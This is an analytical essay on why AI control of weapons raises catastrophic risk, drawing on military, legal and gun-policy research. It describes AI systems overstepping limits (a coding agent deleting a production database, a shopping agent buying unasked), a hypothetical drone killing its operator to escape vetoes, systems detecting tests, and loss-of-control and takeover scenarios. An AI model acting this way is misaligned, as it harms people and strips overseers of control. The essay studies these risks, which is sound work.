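# Why giving AI systems control over weapons makes catastrophic risk harder to reduce

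## The argument against giving AI control of weapons

Weapons that fire by themselves are older than artificial intelligence (AI). A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, and the close-in guns on warships can shoot at an incoming missile without a sailor's order. AI expands what such weapons can do. Armed forces are investing in software that helps weapons search for targets, attack more kinds of targets and move in swarms. For about a decade, lawyers, soldiers and diplomats have argued about these weapons, mostly about whether they can comply with the laws of war and who is responsible when they kill the wrong people.

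A separate argument comes from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm that nobody intended. Its subject is catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on a national or global scale, up to and including human extinction. It runs as follows:

1. Developers cannot yet guarantee what an AI system will do in every situation it meets.
2. The harm from a failure depends on what the system can reach, as well as on what it tends to do.
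3. Weapons make harm fast, large and irreversible.
4. Access to weapons therefore multiplies the cost of any failure, whatever its cause.

Proponents add that weapons make the usual ways of containing a failure less effective, so the risk is harder to reduce as well as larger. Few people dispute the second premise. The main disagreements are about how often AI systems will fail, whether armed forces can stop a failing weapon in time, and whether the military gain justifies the remaining risk.

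### What the terms mean

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2025). Many states share this definition. The weapon attacks when its sensor readings match a "target profile", such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the particular target and, as the ICRC (2026) stresses, cannot determine in advance who or what it will be.

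This definition does not require AI, so mines qualify. It also excludes much of what armed forces use AI for, including missiles that steer themselves to a target a person has picked and decision-support systems, which are software that proposes targets or actions for people to decide on. The safety argument does not follow the same boundary. Mines can malfunction, but they cannot pursue aims of their own. The argument does apply to decision-support systems, because they may mislead the people who fire weapons even though they never fire themselves. It is strongest for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) connected to weapons.

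People can stand in three positions towards a weapon, which Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for a Washington think tank, set out in terms that are now standard:

- Human in the loop: the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack.
- Human on the loop: the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Human out of the loop: the system attacks by itself and nobody can step in in time.

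Weapons with a human on the loop or out of the loop are autonomous weapons. In 2025 the ICRC judged that, apart from mines, almost all autonomous weapons in use had a supervising operator who could intervene.

These labels describe how engineers have built the system, but they don't specify how much the person contributes. Scharre points out that a passenger who is allowed to grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic has "merely the illusion of control". People also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort.

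Opponents of giving AI control of weapons therefore demand meaningful human control, which means that a person must understand what a weapon does and be able to change it, not just formally approve it. Wallach (2023), in *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?*, recalls that the advocacy group Article 36 brought the phrase to United Nations talks in 2015. Within a year every delegation was using it, but with very different meanings.

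The remaining terms apply to AI systems of any kind. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or operators did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system. Affordances are the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, and permissions are the actions it is authorised to take through them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the *Loss of Control Playbook* from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give the example of a system that can reach a social media site and read posts (an affordance) but lacks permission to publish any. For a weapon, the data link to the launcher is an affordance, and the authority to send a firing command over it is a permission.

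### Four ways to fail

Plain error is the most familiar failure. When eight American F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had missed. Scharre, who describes the incident, also cites estimates that software keeps 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines even after some of the most rigorous testing. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, with over 20 million lines, has at least 2,000 errors and perhaps 10,000. Neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, are harder to debug because engineers train them on data instead of writing their rules, so there is no faulty line to look for. In one experiment, such networks identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, in patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines.

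An attacker can also take over or mislead a weapon that works properly by breaking into its software, feeding its sensors false data (spoofing), or learning how it behaves and luring it into a mistake. Unlike the operators of a nuclear reactor, soldiers using a weapon face an enemy who is trying to make it fail. For this reason, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

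A misaligned system competently pursues the wrong goal, without any malfunction or outside interference. Bengio and colleagues describe a small case in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The best-known military example is hypothetical. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed the operator who kept vetoing its strikes and then, after losing points for that, attacked the tower that relayed his orders. News outlets reported this as a simulated test, but the Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the colonel said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. The story shows how a badly chosen objective could turn a human veto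 into an obstacle, but it is not evidence that any system has behaved this way.

Finally, commanders may deliberately misuse a system that does exactly what they order. Aligning the system better with its operators does not prevent this, because it only makes the system obey more reliably. Some human soldiers will refuse an atrocious order or tell a journalist about it, but a commander with enough autonomous weapons needs fewer soldiers.

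Testing reduces errors, security work makes hijacking harder, alignment research addresses misalignment, and law and divided authority address misuse. Limiting what the AI system controls reduces the damage from all four. I think this is the argument's main attraction, because a government can act on it without first deciding which failure is most likely. The approach is harder to apply to misuse, because the people who would have to accept the limit are the ones it restrains.

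On the first premise, Bengio and colleagues state that developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviours a model will exhibit after training, and this is widely accepted. Evidence that AI systems may actively resist control is weaker. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation and called loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. No study scored high on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory, and the review covers systems only up to mid-2025, which are much less capable than today's frontier models.

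The argument doesn't depend on strong evidence of misalignment. Its first premise is only that AI systems aren't guaranteed to use weapons as intended, and the risks of error and hijacking are enough to show that. But the evidence is too weak to support a confident estimate of how often a misaligned system would turn its weapons on the wrong people.

### The arithmetic of harm

The argument fits into a simple formula:

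**expected harm = chance of failure × harm the system can reach × chance it is not stopped in time**

A hypothetical AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given month. If it works in a warehouse, where a failure could kill one person and staff would stop it nine times out of ten, the expected harm is 0.001 × 1 × 0.1, or 0.0001 deaths a month. If the same software controls an armed drone that could kill 50 people, and operators would stop a failure half the time, the expected harm is 0.001 × 50 × 0.5, or 0.025 deaths a month, which is 250 times as much. To get back to the warehouse figure through better engineering alone, developers would have to cut the failure rate to 1 in 250,000 and show that they had done so, which takes a great deal of testing for an event that rare.

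Scharre makes the same point with four radar-hunting weapons, two real and two imagined, that could all carry the same sensor and targeting software. He asks what would happen if that software started to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | What the fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, who launches it at a known or likely radar | Hit one wrong object near the target, within a flight of about four and a half minutes |
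| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon, over a wide area for more than two and a half hours | Hit one wrong object anywhere in that area; operators may be unable to recall others already in the air |
| Imagined drone, human in the loop | The drone proposes, a person approves each strike | Send one missile astray before the person halts the rest |
| Imagined drone, human out of the loop | The drone, for perhaps 8 to 24 hours | Hit wrong objects until it runs out of ammunition |

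The chance of a software fault is the same in every row of the table, but the weapon's reach and the time before somebody can correct the fault vary. Scharre combines these two factors into a single measure, "damage potential".

The formula also shows where the military case is strongest. Automation can lower the first factor, and Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one that people control. At a 2023 summit in The Hague, Wallach heard manufacturers promise thorough testing and generals argue that combat had become too fast for even trained people to respond in time. The formula also leaves out the benefits of a weapon, such as saving a ship's crew by stopping a missile. A fair comparison would weigh the expected harm of having a weapon against that of going without it. By that measure, a supervised short-range defensive gun is probably worth having. The case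 for autonomous weapons gets much weaker as their range, ammunition and freedom to search increase, because they can do more harm and are harder to supervise.

### When every copy fails together

A shared failure, in which one fault appears in every copy of a system at once, matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, but an average does not show it.

Suppose a force has 10,000 identical weapons, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fault that makes it attack the wrong targets. If the faults are independent, as with bad solder joints, one weapon fails on average. The number of failures closely follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, which gives a 37 per cent chance that no weapon fails and about a 1-in-100-million chance that more than ten do. If the fault is instead in software that all 10,000 weapons run, again with a 1-in-10,000 chance, the expected number of failures is still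 one. But there is now a 99.99 per cent chance that no weapon fails and a 1-in-10,000 chance that all of them do. This makes a failure of more than ten weapons about 10,000 times as likely.

The two forces would also look different to their commanders. If the faults are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure, which the commander can have investigated. If the fault is shared, the record will almost always be spotless, leaving nothing to investigate before the fault appears.

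As Scharre observes, people make mistakes in different ways, so thousands of soldiers will hardly ever make exactly the same one at the same moment. This gives human armies some protection against simultaneous failure. Automation bias weakens that protection even when a human is in the loop, because a thousand operators who trust the same faulty recommendation may well err together.

Real forces fall somewhere between the two cases in the example. Copies of a weapon operate in different conditions, and many faults appear only when something triggers them, as the F-22 software fault did when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. Buying from several suppliers or staggering software updates would make simultaneous failures less likely, though both have drawbacks. But a competent enemy who finds a trigger will try to use it against every copy at once.

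### Why weapons complicate the reduction of risk

Engineers and regulators ordinarily make a dangerous technology safer by limiting what it can access, learning from small early failures, shutting it down when it misbehaves, taking time to deliberate, and telling each other what went wrong. Giving an AI system control of weapons weakens all of these methods, though it doesn't eliminate any of them.

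In computer security, the principle of least privilege is to give a system only the access its task requires. This leaves little risk from a system that sorts invoices, but even the minimum access for a system that controls weapons includes lethal force. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen affordances and permissions over time, even where deployers start out careful. Rivalry between armed forces is among the strongest of these pressures.

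Developers have been able to learn from civilian AI mistakes that killed no one. One coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, and a shopping agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Mistakes with weapons can kill people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries under human supervision shot down two friendly aircraft. In a crisis, a mistaken attack could also draw retaliation before anyone has explained that it was a mistake.

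Operators need a working link to a weapon to shut it down, and the enemy will try to jam that link. Jamming is one of the main reasons a military might want autonomy, so the weapons with the strongest military case for autonomy tend to be the ones nobody can call back. An enemy can also try to forge a stop command, which gives designers a reason to make weapons harder to stop. Even a successful shutdown cannot reverse the deaths a weapon has already caused.

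Speed takes away the time to deliberate. The generals Wallach heard may be right that people are too slow for modern combat, but if so, they are also too slow to catch the weapon's mistakes. Understanding a failure can take far longer than noticing one. Scharre recounts that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 knew within seconds that something was wrong, but needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open.

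Openness may be the hardest to keep. Nuclear power became much safer after Three Mile Island, largely because of what the industry learned from the accident. Armed forces have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since publishing a flaw in their weapons would show enemies where to strike. But Wallach expects commanders to also use national security as an excuse when their weapons set off an unintended escalation.

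Existing practice shows that armed forces can keep some of these safeguards when they choose to. According to the ICRC, they generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and many of the weapons are fixed in place. These limits restrict what the weapons can hit and help human supervisors remain effective. The ICRC also warns that trends towards offensive weapons, swarms and a broader range of targets are eroding these limits.

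### How bad it could get, and what to withhold

Not every loss of control is a catastrophe, and the *Loss of Control Playbook* tries to grade them. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of AI systems escaping control, and could put an economic cost on 12. They sort events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

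- Deviation is harm that people can contain easily, below a threshold of about $1.4 billion that the playbook adapts from a US government risk assessment. The deleted database belongs here.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. One of the playbook's illustrations is an AI system that escalates a military conflict until both sides are bombing each other.
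- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects everyone, as human extinction would. The other four scenarios fall here.

The grades provide useful vocabulary, but they are rather shaky as measurements. The playbook uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so its graph cannot show an event that is severe but over in ten minutes, as an accidental salvo of missiles might be.

In a footnote, the playbook rules out some deployments regardless of their benefits and safeguards. Its example is direct control of nuclear weapons, where losing control would have "critical and absolute consequences". The rest of the playbook helps explain why safeguards would not be enough. Even if researchers solved misalignment, ordinary malfunctions could still happen, and nobody could prove in advance that they never would. In terms of the formula, the harm in reach is close to unlimited and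 the chance of stopping a launched missile is poor, so safety depends on a failure rate that nobody can verify. People also make mistakes with nuclear weapons, and a flat rule would forbid even an AI system that made fewer. But a government would need some way of knowing that the system made fewer, and there is no track record of nuclear war to learn from.

Outside such absolute cases, the question is which kinds of access to grant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control, which are a system's capabilities, its propensity to use them harmfully, and its deployment environment. It describes that environment by how critical the surrounding systems are, what access the AI system has, and what permissions it holds. An AI system that controls weapons would rate high on all three. However, the report recommends no policy and notes that restricting AI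 in critical settings also gives up benefits. In February 2026, it judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control and reported wide disagreement among experts about the future.

*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, May 2026) proposes three steps for choosing which affordances and permissions to withhold from an AI system. A defence or intelligence agency first tests the system on questions that resemble its real job. The agency then works out which affordances and permissions the system would need to act on its wrong answers. Finally, it withholds those needed for the wrong actions but not for the right one.

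Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an assistant that handles classified records. An analyst with clearance up to "secret" asks it to summarise notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no classification mark. The right answer is to propose markings for those lines, leave them out of the summary and refer them to a human reviewer. The wrong answers are to mark the lines on its own authority or to include them as they stand. So the agency withholds two permissions, to edit the notes and to summarise unmarked lines, and the assistant can still do its job. The researchers acknowledge that benchmarks can be biased, unrealistic or incomplete, and that AI systems may recognise when they are being tested. The method also depends on the agency being able to enforce the restrictions.

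Restricting permissions works in this example because the wrong actions need permissions that the right action doesn't. This is rarely true of weapons. Firing at an enemy tank and firing at a school bus require the same permission, and an agency that withholds it no longer has an autonomous weapon. The agency can still limit the harm the weapon could do by restricting where and how long it operates, what types of target it can attack and how many shots it can fire. Beyond that, it can require the system to ask a human before firing, but safety then depends on how well that person can judge what the system proposes.

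## The comparison with keeping guns from children and unstable people

People already withhold weapons from one another because of doubts about judgment. Parents lock guns away from small children, and American courts can order a person in crisis to hand theirs over. The comparison with AI is informal, but it has the structure of an argument:

1. People withhold guns from anyone whose judgment they cannot rely on, without first proving that this person will do harm.
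2. This is reasonable, because a shooting is irreversible and withholding a gun costs little.
3. Nobody can yet rely on the judgment of AI systems either.
4. People should therefore withhold weapons from AI systems without waiting for proof that they will do harm.

This comparison likens the AI system to a child given a gun, while the arms trade likens AI weapons to the gun itself. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, wants the United States to stop being the world's police and become "the world gun store". Richard Stevens, a lawyer who criticises this idea in Mind Matters' *Autonomous AI War Technology Delivers Killer Robots*, objects that a gun stays under a person's continuous control, whereas Anduril's machines can find and strike targets without a person. A post by Lucas on the forum LessWrong is closer to the argument above, though it never mentions children. Lucas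 grants that intelligent weapons may be more precise and may spare soldiers' lives, but wants to limit them because a system that behaves unpredictably could turn its weapons on the people it was meant to protect.

The first two premises depend on facts about guns. If a person without a gun would kill with something else, or if laws restricting access made no difference, the comparison would fail regardless of the facts about AI.

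### Whether the weapon changes the outcome

The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang argued in 1958 that the absence of a gun would prevent few killings, because the offender would pick another weapon to reach the same goal. Zimring tested this claim in *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968), using Chicago police records from 1965 to 1967. He compared guns with knives, which he judged the most dangerous of the likely substitutes.

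| Weapon | Non-fatal attacks | Deaths | Deaths per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 16,127 | 391 | 2.4 |
| Gun | 5,583 | 777 | 12.2 |

An attack with a gun was about five times as likely to kill as an attack with a knife. The difference may reflect intent rather than the weapon, if people who want to kill choose guns and people who want to wound choose knives. Police files do not record intent, so Zimring looked for indirect evidence of it. In 1967, 82 per cent of the city's homicides grew out of quarrels over matters such as money, drink and domestic life, and in 54 per cent of cases the police noted that the killer, the victim or both had been drinking. Seventy per cent of the people shot dead had a single wound, which suggests that most of the killers stopped firing with bullets left. Gun killings and knife killings were also equally likely to grow out of quarrels.

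Zimring then examined four weeks of assault reports. Of the knife attacks, 70% had caused a wound to the head, neck, chest, back or abdomen, compared with 56% of the gun attacks. By that measure the people with knives were at least as serious as those with guns, yet their attacks killed less than a sixth as often. The measure is imperfect, since a bullet in the leg may be a badly aimed shot at the chest. But Zimring also calculated that, even if every gun attack was in earnest, more than three-quarters of the reported knife attacks would have to have been half-hearted for a difference in intent to explain his main result.

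Comparing guns with other guns avoids part of this problem, provided that attackers don't choose a calibre (the width of the bullet) according to how badly they want to kill. Zimring made this comparison in 1972, and Braga and Cook (2018) repeated it with better data in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*. They studied 511 criminal shootings in Boston between 2010 and 2014, of which 220 were fatal, and were able to identify the calibre in 367. The odds of death were 2.3 times as high with medium-calibre guns as with small-calibre ones, and 4.5 times as high with large-calibre ones. If small bullets killed one victim in ten, those odds would mean that medium bullets killed about one in five and large ones about one in three.

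Calibre had no significant link with the motive for the shooting, the number of shots, or the number and location of the wounds, as if the guns had been assigned at random. Braga and Cook estimate that if every attacker had carried a small-calibre gun and nothing else had changed, Boston would have had 39.5 per cent fewer gun homicides. They acknowledge that the guns weren't actually assigned at random, so the people with bigger guns may have been more determined in ways the files don't show. Still, both sets of data make it hard to maintain that intent alone decides who dies.

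How many killers would find another way is less certain. Braga and Cook cite a survey in which the research organisation RAND asked gun policy experts to suppose that a policy had prevented some gun homicides, and to estimate what share would happen anyway by other means. The median answer was 90 per cent among experts who favoured permissive gun laws and 20 per cent among those who favoured restrictive ones. These figures are opinions, and they divide along political lines. Zimring accepted that a professional assassin without a gun would turn to something like dynamite, and argued only that most killers are not like that.

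### Whether withholding works

Child-access prevention laws let prosecutors charge adults who intentionally or accidentally give children unsupervised access to a gun. Researchers estimated in 2018 that 4.6 million American children lived in homes with at least one loaded, unlocked gun, according to The Trace (2020), a news outlet that covers gun violence. Very few of those children will ever shoot anyone, but the laws cover all of them, and prosecutors don't have to show that a particular child was dangerous.

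American states adopted these laws at different times, which gives researchers something close to an experiment. *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws* (Schell, Cefalu and colleagues, 2020) used changes in state law between 1970 and 2016 to estimate how three kinds of gun law affected firearm deaths. The evidence was strongest for child-access laws. This method cannot rule out that the states passing such laws were also changing in other ways, but it is much better than comparing states with strict laws to states with lax ones.

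The evidence on adults is more limited. "Unstable people" is a misleading label for the adults whose guns a court can remove, because it suggests a psychiatric category. Most people with a mental illness are not violent towards others, and an extreme risk protection order, or "red flag" order, requires no diagnosis. *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* (Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues, 2024) explains that a judge looks for signs of imminent danger, such as recent threats or other dangerous conduct, whatever their cause. The order bars the person from having or buying guns, for no more than a year in most states. In an emergency a court can issue a temporary order at once, but it must hold a hearing within about a week to a month, at which the state has to prove the danger.

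Swanson and colleagues traced 4,583 people who had received such orders in California, Connecticut, Maryland and Washington. Forty-five later died by suicide, 20 of them with a gun. To estimate how many would have died without the orders, the researchers went through these steps:

- They worked backwards from the deaths to the number of attempts, using published survival rates. About nine in ten people who attempt suicide with a gun die, while about nine in ten who use other methods survive. The 45 deaths implied roughly 816 attempts, nearly all without a gun.
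- They assumed that, without the orders, 39 per cent of those attempts would have involved a gun.
- On that assumption about 315 people would have died, so the orders averted some 269 suicides, or one for every 17 orders.

With a lower estimate of how often gun owners use a gun in suicide attempts, 28 per cent, the figure becomes one suicide averted for every 23 orders. Both figures come from a model, and nobody observed the 816 attempts it uses. Because most methods seldom kill, the researchers inferred 794 of those attempts from only 25 deaths. A few more or fewer deaths would change the result substantially, and the researchers could not calculate a margin of error.

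Two studies of larger populations found weaker evidence of a benefit. *Extreme risk protection order policies and suicide risk among handgun owners* draws on over 38 million registered voters in California and estimates that the orders reduced suicides by 4.2 per 100,000 handgun owners. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 9.7 to a rise of 1.25, so the result is also consistent with no effect. Swanson and colleagues discuss a study of San Diego County that found no significant change in suicide or violent crime. They point out that courts there had issued only 355 orders in four years among 2.6 million people, too few to noticeably change the county's totals even if every order worked.

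The most recent evidence on violence against others is UC Davis Health's *Data suggests ‘red flag’ laws are linked to sustained reductions in arrests* (2026), which covers 679 Californians who received orders from 2016 to 2019. Compared with the six months before the order, arrests for violent crime were 71 per cent lower while it was in force and 75 per cent lower in the six months after it expired. These are large drops, but the study compares people only with their own past. Courts issue orders when someone is at their worst, and many people would have calmed down anyway. Arrests may have stayed low once people could have their guns back because the orders had a lasting benefit, or because the crisis had passed.

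RAND (2026) has spent a decade grading this kind of research, and the latest edition of its review covers 18 types of policy and 207 studies. "Supportive" is its highest grade, followed by "moderate" and "limited", and most combinations of policy and outcome earn no more than "inconclusive". Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports these grades from the new edition:

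| Policy | Effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Child-access laws | Fewer gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among the young | Supportive |
| Waiting periods before a purchase | Fewer gun suicides and fewer homicides | Moderate |
| Gun bans for people under domestic violence restraining orders | Fewer killings of partners | Moderate |
| Extreme risk protection orders | Fewer suicides | Limited |

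RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) had already given child-access laws a high grade, reporting supportive evidence that they reduce gun homicides and self-inflicted gun injuries among young people. The Trace (2024) reported that there was still too little research to say whether risk orders prevent gun homicides or mass shootings.

The gun research supports some parts of the comparison better than others. There is good evidence that deadlier weapons kill more people in otherwise similar attacks, and good evidence for keeping guns from children as a group. Identifying individual dangerous adults and keeping guns from them looks promising for preventing suicide but remains unproven for preventing murder. This evidence suits the argument about AI fairly well, because that argument proposes a general rule for a class of systems, much like the rule for children.

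### The person who hands over the gun

In the United States and other common-law countries, the doctrine of negligent entrustment makes people liable if they hand a dangerous object to someone they know, or have reason to know, is likely to misuse it. Lending a car to a drunk friend is the standard example. The injured person must also show that the recipient's unfitness to use the object led to the injury. The fault lies in the decision to hand the object over, so an adult who gives a small child a gun can be liable for a shooting even though the child is too young to be at fault.

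The logic of entrustment is attractive for AI because it holds people responsible for giving a system a weapon, whatever the system then decides. Nobody can sue or jail a targeting program, and everyone who built, bought or deployed it could otherwise use "the system made the decision" as an excuse.

The doctrine's knowledge requirement fits AI systems less well. A child's age or a friend's slurred speech is a warning, but an AI system that has passed its tests gives no such sign. Its developers know in general that they cannot predict everything it will do, but a court would usually want a more specific reason to expect trouble. Supporters of the comparison would have to argue that general unpredictability is enough of a warning when the object is a weapon. That seems right to me for a new system with a wide choice of targets, but much less so for a ship's defensive gun that has worked for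 decades.

Responsibility is also spread across more people. A single parent can be responsible for locking up a gun, but with an armed drone, a developer trains the model, a contractor connects it to the drone, a ministry approves the purchase and a commander sends it out. Each can say they relied on somebody else's checks. Courts may never decide who was responsible, since US law, for example, exempts the military's wartime combat activities from ordinary injury claims. For armed forces, negligent entrustment is therefore more useful as a moral standard than as a legal remedy.

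The research on children suggests that the duty should apply before any harm is done. Napoletano reports that child-access laws have their clearest effect when they require people to store guns safely, and a weaker one when they only punish an adult after a child has used the gun. Likewise, threatening a commander with blame after a massacre would be a poor substitute for checks before deployment, because the military may never hold an inquiry, whether it wins or loses the war.

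### Where the comparison holds

Children and AI systems can both be skilled without understanding what the skill is for. A ten-year-old may shoot accurately and still not understand what death is. The AI agent that learned to run to a coin's usual place did well at its task but failed once the coin was moved. A 2021 article on the news site Common Dreams raises the question of whether an autonomous weapon could distinguish enemy soldiers from 12-year-olds playing with toy guns. More accurate sensors might help with that, but they would not help a system that had learned the wrong rule about whom to attack.

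It is also difficult to tell which AI systems are safe, as it is with people. If one risk order in 17 averts a suicide, the other 16 do not, though some may prevent other harm. Judges cannot tell in advance which order will matter, so they take guns from many people to save a few. Most people find this acceptable because the loss is temporary and the alternative is a death. AI testers have a similar problem, which is worse when a system recognises that it is being tested.

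Swanson and colleagues note that people who survive a suicide attempt are unlikely to die in a later one, so the absence of a gun often saves a life for good, even though it does nothing about the despair behind the attempt. Removing the gun leaves time to treat the cause of the danger, which is the reply to critics who complain that risk orders leave that cause untouched. Withholding weapons from an AI system likewise doesn't fix misalignment, but if the system fails without killing anyone, developers can study and retrain it.

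The comparison also leaves room for supervised use. Child-access laws concern *unsupervised* access, and many parents teach their children to shoot at a range. The equivalent for AI is a human in the loop or on the loop, and Luckey says that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch". But a parent at a range stands within arm's reach, sees what the child sees and can push the barrel down. An operator watching a dozen drones through a link that the enemy is jamming has none of these advantages, and so has much less control.

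According to research on domestic violence, laws that forbid abusers to own guns work better when they also require abusers to surrender the guns they already have. In the terms used for AI, a ban alone removes the permission but leaves the affordance, which is the means to act. Similarly, instructing an AI system never to fire without approval is a weaker safeguard than not connecting it to the launcher.

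### Where it breaks down

The comparison is weakest in its second premise, that withholding weapons sacrifices little, which is false for many military uses. A child without a gun misses perhaps some hunting or sport, but an army without autonomous weapons may lose soldiers doing a job that a machine could have done. Governments also worry about what their rivals are building, whereas parents don't have to worry that the family next door is arming its children. The argument can survive this, but only by weighing the benefits of withholding each weapon against what would be lost, which takes much more work than deciding to keep guns from children.

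A child also can't build or steal an arsenal, while a sufficiently capable AI system might. Zimring's work distinguishes the drunken quarrel from the professional assassin. Removing the gun does most good in the quarrel, where no one has a settled plan to kill. Software errors and badly specified goals resemble the quarrel because they also involve no such plan. So does a system with a sabotaged data feed, since its own aims are harmless. But a highly capable system determined to do harm would be more like the assassin, and withholding one weapon would not stop it from looking for another.

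The comparison is also too reassuring because a child with a gun is a single danger, while a shared failure would affect every copy of an AI model at once. The Common Dreams article illustrates this with Scharre's image of a "runaway gun", a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the soldier lets go of the trigger. The soldier can at least point the gun at the ground, but nobody has an equivalent way to contain a targeting algorithm in use across a continent.

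Children become adults, and an adult with a long clean record has given others some reason to trust them. Orders that keep guns from people in crisis expire because crises usually pass. Developers instead replace an AI system with a new version, which may behave differently where the old one was reliable, and a good record in exercises may not carry over to war. An armed force would have to decide how far to rely on the old version's record when judging the new one, and there is no accepted way of doing that.

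Supporters of military AI could fairly say that the comparison ignores what engineers can do with software that parents can't do with a child. Engineers can run an AI system through a million simulated battles, examine its workings, undo a bad update and build a weapon that recognises only radars. Armies also give rifles to 18-year-olds, whose judgment is far from perfect, after months of training and under strict discipline. On this view, a recruit is a better comparison than a child, and the right response to doubtful judgment is to extend trust in stages. One reply to Lucas's post adds that armed forces are cautious and more likely than most institutions to insist on safeguards.

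The recruit is a good comparison for a narrow weapon with a long history of testing, but a less convincing one for a frontier model. An instructor has a lifetime of experience with other people, so when a recruit passes a course on whom not to shoot, the instructor can assume the recruit understood roughly what any person would have. Developers have less basis for assuming this about a frontier model, since the agent that ran to the empty spot had also passed its training.

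### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof differs between children and unstable adults. The state has to prove that an adult is dangerous before it can keep his guns from him, usually by clear and convincing evidence. For a child, the law presumes that unsupervised access is unsafe, without proof about that particular child. The argument against giving AI systems control over weapons relies on the rule for children, so anyone making it has to explain why the rule for adults does not apply.

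American courts make the state prove its case before taking an adult's guns because the order takes away a constitutional right and a wrong decision injures the person who loses them. No AI system has a legal right to bear arms, and declining to arm one does it no injustice. A commander or manufacturer may lose something valuable, but they can be asked to show that a weapon is safe enough, just as they already have to show that it works. The comparison therefore supports putting the burden of proof on whoever arms the system. It also suggests that the burden should grow with the damage the system could do, since the same attack kills more people with a deadlier weapon.

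The gun research doesn't show how likely an AI system is to fail. Zimring, in one study, and Braga and Cook, in another, measured how often people died once an attack had happened. Neither study measured how often a machine would attack the wrong person, and the fivefold difference between knives and guns can't be applied to drones. A person who thinks AI failures will be very rare can accept all the gun research and still believe that a careful military could meet the burden of proof. Settling that disagreement requires evidence about the weapons and the people who supervise them.

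## The objection that a capable AI would not need to be given weapons

Another objection is that an AI system capable enough to threaten humanity could build weapons, steal them or manage without them, so refusing to give it any would not prevent the worst outcome. If this were right, evidence about weapons and their supervisors would matter much less. Some of the people most worried about AI hold this view. They don't defend arming AI systems, but they think the effort that goes into preventing it should go elsewhere.

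### A dispute on LessWrong

In his 2023 LessWrong post *Limit intelligent weapons*, Lucas Pfeifer argues that weapons are the most direct means of attack for an AI system that has gone wrong, so limiting them limits the damage. In the comments, he gives the example of a language model that falls into a bad loop, perhaps because of somebody's joke, and starts trying to destroy humanity. It writes a small program, an unsuspecting user installs it, and the program uses other computers to send orders to autonomous weapons. In this example, the number of deaths depends on how powerful and intelligent those weapons are.

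Many of the replies were critical. One commenter put the main objection as a dilemma:

1. If an AI system uses weapons against its operators' wishes, they will try to stop it.
2. If they eventually succeed, humanity survives, however terrible the damage.
3. If they never succeed, the system is so capable that it could have obtained weapons without being given any.
4. Either way, giving the system weapons does not decide whether humanity survives.

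The commenter granted that keeping weapons from AI might save lives, but thought extinction needed its own plan because people would get no chance to learn from it and try again, as they can after a disaster they survive.

Other critics doubted that weapons are the most dangerous thing an AI system could get hold of. Most ways of gaining power involve no weapons, and a system with money can pay people to do what it can't do itself. The Chinese company NetDragon Websoft had already made a chatbot a chief executive. An AI system that outcompeted human firms could buy farmland and put it to other uses, slowly shrinking the food supply without any employee realising what the work was leading to. Humans have similarly wiped out many species by taking their habitat rather than hunting them.

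Pfeifer replied that economic changes take months or years, whereas weapons can destroy a city in a day. He also thought banks could catch an AI system amassing money by checking account holders' identities in person. Slower harm does leave more time to respond, but people who profit from a company run by AI have a reason to leave it running.

Some critics argued that launching every nuclear weapon in the world would still leave survivors, and that a system that fired only a few would unite humanity against AI. This may be true, but they also expected a full launch to kill millions or even billions of people.

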